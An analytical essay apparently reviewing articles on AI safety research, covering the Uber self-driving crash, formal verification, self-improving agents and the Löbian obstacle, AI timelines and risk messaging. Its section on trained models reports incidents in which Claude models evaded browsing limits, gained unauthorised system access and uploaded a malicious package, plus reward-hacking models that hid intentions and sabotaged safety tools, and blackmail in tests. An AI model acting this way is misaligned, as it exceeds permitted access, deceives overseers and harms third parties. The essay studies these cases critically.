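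The failure of specification was worse, because Uber could have foreseen it. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported that people sometimes crossed between junctions, and Uber trained the operators to expect this. Yet the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The specification also included the one-second delay and the rule against braking to soften a collision. The software followed both, and a correctness proof could have confirmed that it always waited the full second without showing that the delay was unsafe.

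Uber also faced an ethical decision, though not the kind the article discussed. It had to decide how much danger its tests could impose on people who had not agreed to take part. Nobody had to choose between the operator and Herzberg, since braking earlier would have protected Herzberg at little risk to the operator. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that Uber "did not make safety the top priority". The board listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing cause, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

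After the crash, Uber put a second person in each car, left Volvo's braking on and programmed the software to allow for pedestrians anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay, and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. None of these changes required agreement on an ethical theory, which supports Ramana Kumar's distinction. Uber had not made them before Herzberg's death because it was not concerned enough about pedestrians.

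### Whether a specification can be neutral

One objection to the distinction is that choosing a specification already means choosing values. Kumar accepts part of this by tying "safe" to the values of a system's users and beneficiaries. But that still leaves out Herzberg, who was neither a user nor a beneficiary. A car could reliably serve its passengers and its manufacturer and still endanger everyone else. Setting the length of a braking delay, the acceptable rate of false alarms or the distance to leave in case of ice means weighing one group's convenience against another's safety.

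Kumar would presumably reply by pointing to the words "largely independent". His claim is about methods, which do work for many different goals. KeYmaera X can check a rule that protects pedestrians as easily as one that protects passengers' comfort, and users of Liu and colleagues' program can set whatever target detection rate they choose. A written specification also gives people something definite to argue about. If Uber had published its rule about the one-second delay, someone outside the company might well have objected.

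The reply is convincing for research tools and much less so for finished products. Engineers can improve a theorem prover without deciding whom a car should protect, but a company that puts the car on a public road has made that decision, even if nobody discussed it. Creighton's article does not mention this difference when it offers Uber's cars as an example of research moving ahead of the debate. The tools are not perfectly neutral either, since they suit requirements that people can state as distances, speeds and error rates. It is easier, for example, to write a formula for "never come within a metre of a cyclist" than for "drive considerately".

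### HAL 9000 and trained models

Dietterich ends his interview by discussing HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills members of its crew. In his view, HAL "was just doing what it had been programmed to do" and had not gone rogue. He says the big risk, as with any software, is that people build the wrong system and it does the wrong thing.

This fits Uber's braking rules well, but current language models less well. Their developers choose the training data and decide what to reward, but they do not write the behaviour line by line. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic says the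 cases had minimal real-world impact, but in the browsing case Claude still looked for another way to do something the limits were there to stop.

More serious incidents happened in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. This is consistent with Dietterich's view, because people gave the model a hacking task and a false description of its surroundings. But Anthropic also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and was willing to do harm in narrow pursuit of its task. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious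 package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5, so a configuration mistake does not explain this case. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The tests ran without the safeguards Anthropic applies to generally released models, so this rate is not an estimate of how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

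Training can also produce behaviour that nobody asked for. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on a November 2025 Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating at the task. The model, which had trained on real coding exercises, began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools. In other tests, Claude used blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced this to internet text portraying AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. Anthropic says it has removed the behaviour from newer models.

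Dietterich's broader point still holds, because in all these cases people did build the wrong system. But "programmed" suggests that someone could have found the fault by reading the program, as an engineer could have found Uber's one-second delay. A trained model has no line of code that contains the fault. This evidence supports Kumar's distinction fairly well. People hardly need to settle their ethical differences to agree that a model should not upload malware to a public repository, but developers lack a way to make the model reliably refrain.

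For now they rely partly on alarms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. This is close to Dietterich's scheme of an alarm followed by a safe action, and it has the same tradeoff between missed cases and false alarms. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has also taken the simpler precaution of cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations.

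## Self-improvement, forecasts and the case for starting early

Besides describing alarms and braking proofs for machines that people already use, Creighton gives reasons to care about machines that nobody had built, though no single article contains the whole case. Bart Selman, the Cornell computer scientist, expected machines to match a young adult's knowledge within decades and saw human-level AI as a step towards something more capable. The governance article quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the danger to humanity. Engineers can foresee some of the problems however AI develops. André Platzer's cars must stop in time whatever software drives them, and Ramana Kumar expects any highly capable agent to be able to improve itself. Few people were working on such problems, and Jade Leung of GovAI told Creighton that long-term AI governance remained "a neglected mission".

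The articles barely defend the claim about danger. Bostrom calls superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced", but Creighton does not give his reasons. She could at least have given readers expert opinion to weigh by citing *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of machine learning researchers that GovAI's co-director Allan Dafoe co-wrote. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that the survey's median respondent put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction at 5%.

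The case for starting early also requires that research done decades ahead still be useful when the machines arrive, a premise none of the articles defends.

### Starting before anyone knows the date

Creighton ends the governance article by arguing that the "lack of projections" is why people must invest in AI strategy research soon. But projections existed, and GovAI's directors had helped to produce them. Besides Dafoe's survey, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported one in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Its median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Dafoe's narrower point was that forecasters have no past cases to learn from, because nobody has ever seen an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself far more intelligent.

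Even a complete lack of forecasts would not show that research should start now, because the danger might be a century away. In a 2014 essay on the timing of such work, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave as a reason for waiting that people are "nearsighted" about the future. Early researchers may pick the wrong risk, or solve a problem that later tools would have made easy. He thought it plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

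Ord also reported a counterargument from Owen Cotton-Barratt. If the danger comes early, few people will have worked on it, so each extra year of work will matter more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it comes after researchers have done a total of 100 years of work, and a 90% chance that it comes after 10,000. Suppose also that the value of an extra year is inversely proportional to that total. A year of work now helps in both cases and is worth 0.1/100 + 0.9/10,000 = 0.00109. A year of work later helps only in the second case and is worth 0.00009, about a twelfth as much. If nearsightedness wastes nine tenths of the early work, most of that advantage disappears.

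The answer therefore depends on the kind of work. Ord thought that choosing a direction and recruiting people should come early, because their benefits build up and do not depend on guessing the details correctly. GovAI was doing roughly this in 2018, so Creighton's conclusion was sound for its programme, even though her reason for it was not. Leung said much of GovAI's work was framing the issues. Dafoe wanted to find the most important problems and recruit people to work on them, and he expected a much more substantial research community within two years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord recalls not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they first met about ten years ago, and says the field now has hundreds of practitioners.

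A better reason is the size of the possible loss. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, about one per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. The usual objection is that anyone could then block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. But that reply relies on estimates of the risk, so it cannot support an argument that assumes we have none. His principle also shows only that the risk deserves attention, and people would still need to find research that reduces it.

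### An agent that builds its successor

Kumar's research was the kind of specific, early work that Ord warns about in his essay. Creighton first distinguishes learning from self-improvement. A program that learns gets better at its task but needs people to supply new code or a new training method. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system redesigns itself and so becomes better at redesigning itself. Kumar says this could lead to AGI given two "mostly uncontroversial" assumptions: that highly competent agents are possible, and that a series of small improvements can produce them.

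Creighton adds that the process will quickly produce exponential growth in intelligence, but this does not follow from Kumar's assumptions, which imply that a path exists but not how fast a system could move along it. If every redesign improved a system by 10%, ten redesigns would make it 2.6 times as capable. If the first gain were 10% and each later gain were half the previous one, the system would never become more than about 21% better. Ord told Rob Wiblin in a 2026 interview that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but that the possibility is credible enough to prepare for.

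Kumar describes a self-improving system as a parent agent that turns into, or builds, a child agent. The parent's effects on the world include everything its descendants do, so an otherwise safe parent is unsafe if its child is dangerous. Kumar told Creighton that he did not want to solve this by forbidding self-improvement, the obvious precaution. He stated this as an aim, without giving a reason to share it. Someone whose main concern is avoiding disaster might well prefer a ban, and Ord now favours a moratorium on superintelligence.

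Kumar's stronger objection to allowing only limited improvements, such as extra memory, is that telling safe changes from unsafe ones would require a deep understanding of self-improvement, which would probably solve the whole problem. A company could instead require a person to approve every change, without first defining which changes are dangerous. But this works only while people can understand the changes, and Kumar wants a method for child systems too capable for people to check directly.

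The parent has the same difficulty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarizes a report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that a parent able to predict a smarter child's every action would already be as smart as the child. The parent has to reason more abstractly, much as a programmer can expect a chess program to win without knowing its moves. One way is to let the child take any action it can prove safe, which requires the parent to trust the child's proofs.

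If parent and child reason from the same axioms, the parent then has to prove this about its own proof system, for any statement φ:

If φ is provable, then φ is true.

If φ is 0 = 1, which is false, the line amounts to the claim that 0 = 1 cannot be proved, which means that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove this claim.

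Löb's theorem also prevents the parent from trusting the child about just one statement, such as "this action is safe". If a system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" for a particular φ, it can prove φ. The parent can therefore vouch for the child's proof only when the parent could have proved the action safe itself, so the smarter child adds nothing. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* gives the standard name for this failure of trust, the Löbian obstacle.

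### Counting down the updates

A parent can trust a child that assumes less. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes a system in which the extra assumptions are that certain enormous infinite sets exist, one inside another. A parent that assumes three of these sets can trust the proofs of a child that assumes two, and that child can trust a grandchild that assumes one. Each generation assumes one fewer set, so the assumptions run out after a few generations.

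Fallenstein and Kumar use the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If every version keeps the same replacement mechanism, people need to verify that mechanism only once. A problem arises when an update may also change the mechanism.

Model polymorphism avoids this by replacing the fixed number of sets with a variable, t. The system installs a new version only if it comes with a proof that, for every t, the version and its successors will behave safely through t updates, assuming t of the large sets. If the parent must be safe for t + 1 updates, installing the child uses one, so the child needs to be safe for only t. The child's proof assumes t sets, and the parent can accept it by assuming t + 1. Because both numbers fall by one with each update, the child can require exactly the same proof for its own successor.

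The method still requires accepting, without a proof inside the system, that there are enough large sets for every t. Set theorists often study a stronger assumption that would guarantee this, but the method won't help a reader who doubts it.

Fallenstein and Kumar got the underlying logic to work in a proof-checking program. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced that they would build toy agents next, with an FLI grant that Creighton's article does not mention. By 2019 Kumar described proving a theorem about several steps of self-modification as a massive undertaking. He told Creighton that the team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and had a better idea of what building a prototype would require, which suggests the team had not finished one.

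### What Gödel's theorem leaves open

Creighton quotes Kumar's accurate statement that the theorem makes it "difficult" for agents to show that their successors' proofs are reliable. But just before this, she goes much further, writing that an AI system cannot use its own reasoning to determine whether its reasoning is good. The theorem rules out one kind of proof, but it does not stop a system from finding mistakes in its own arguments, testing its methods on problems with known answers, or becoming more confident in a method that keeps working. People also improve their reasoning without being able to prove it consistent.

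Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent. A consistent system can still be wrong about the world, such as about how well a car brakes on ice. Creighton undercuts her own claim at the end of the article, where Kumar suggests that another MIRI method, logical inductors, could offer a satisfying form of self-referential reasoning.

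MIRI concedes in its summary that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, and the developers of today's language models do not prove theorems about the successors those models help build. But the approach has become more practical. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes programs that can rewrite the rules they run by, as long as each change comes with a proof that a small, trusted checker can verify. A language model can propose both the change and the proof. In one demonstration, the checker accepts a new rule that treats a number placed before other numbers as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because that would alter what existing programs do. This works well when people can state exactly what must stay the same, which nobody can yet do for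 a language model's values.

Salib (2024) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same difficulty in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. An AI system that makes paper clips might build a stronger one to collect steel, and the stronger system might then take apart the hardware the first one runs on. A system able to foresee this would have good reason not to build a successor it could not align. Salib predicts that progress would pause at roughly human level if AI systems controlled it. At present, however, companies decide whether to build the next model, and they have strong reasons to continue.

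### The forecasts and the events

In 2016 Vincent Conitzer said in an interview for the Future of Life Institute article that AI as flexible as a person was still "quite far away", which to a computer scientist might mean "on the order of decades". Two years later, Creighton reported a more detailed forecast from Selman. He expected that in ten years people would still find machines "very much lacking in understanding", and that in twenty or thirty they would probably have a young adult's knowledge.

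Selman's ten years end in 2028, but his forecast already looks too slow. Language models have far more factual knowledge than most young adults, about twelve years before his earliest date. Understanding is harder to judge, and the Claude models that misread signs that they were on the real internet clearly lacked some. But it is hard to describe AI as very much lacking in understanding when it solves problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

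Selman also thought human-like reasoning required a break with pattern recognition. He measured progress by how many facts a reasoning program could combine, which had grown from 200 or 300 to millions in about 25 years. Developers instead mostly scaled up systems that learn patterns from text, and those systems gained much of the reasoning ability as they grew. Kumar's list of possible routes to AGI did include scaling up existing machine learning methods.

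AI has also begun to speed up AI research, though people still run the process. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main results. Since October 2025, the combined test scores of Anthropic's models have risen by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, while other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. On those figures, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The public version of METR's report leaves out key evidence for its view that growth in computing power does not explain the change, so outsiders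 cannot fully check it.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied heavily on METR's estimate when they brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Some of the same forecasters had earlier overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their 2025 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

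Other forecasts are much more spread out. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. The surveyed researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, which shows how much the forecasts depend on the wording of the question. Both dates were much earlier than in a survey the year before. Conitzer's "decades" may turn out right for some definitions of human-like AI, but anyone who took it as a reason to wait would have lost useful time.

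Shorter timelines strengthen the case for having started early, but they don't show that every early project was worthwhile. Conitzer's team studied a way of learning from human choices, and developers now use a related method. Kumar correctly predicted that AI would help build its successors, but his team worked on agents that reason by formal proof, and today's AI works differently. Ord's warning about nearsightedness applies much more to Kumar's solution than to his choice of problem.

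### Terminators, existential threats and missing critics

The tone of the articles changed faster than the evidence did. The 2016 article tells readers "yay! No Terminator-styled apocalypse", at least for the next few years. The 2018 governance article ends with Bostrom's remark that superintelligence is probably "the last challenge we will ever face". Much of the difference comes from whom the writer interviewed or quoted. Conitzer worked on decisions that software already makes and thought a robot apocalypse would not be a threat for a long time, while Bostrom had written a book about superintelligence. Because most of the articles follow one researcher or programme, readers could easily miss that these people disagreed about how urgent the danger was.

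Creighton opens the Selman article with Rodney Brooks's doubts about pattern recognition, but a few paragraphs later she cites a "consensus among AI experts" that machine reasoning is progressing rapidly, without naming an expert or a survey. Nobody in the governance article doubts that superintelligence deserves priority, though critics who did were easy to find. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2016 article in *Nature* by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo as an early source of the worry that misguided fears about AI could divert resources. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) examines separately each step in the argument from intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. Creighton could have asked a sceptic about the same steps in 2018.

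Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

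The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

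This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present problems. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, and it does not show how governments and donors divide their money, which was Crawford and Calo's concern. The participants also read headlines, whereas Creighton's readers got a long interview with an expert.

Raising concern doesn't necessarily get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. In their tests, messages about nearer harms, such as threats to jobs, relationships and mental health, did better. They work for organisations that try to influence opinion and policy, so they know the practical problem well but also have a stake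 in the answer. If they are right, the example of a child on a bicycle was a better way to hold a general reader's attention than the warning about the last challenge humanity will ever face.
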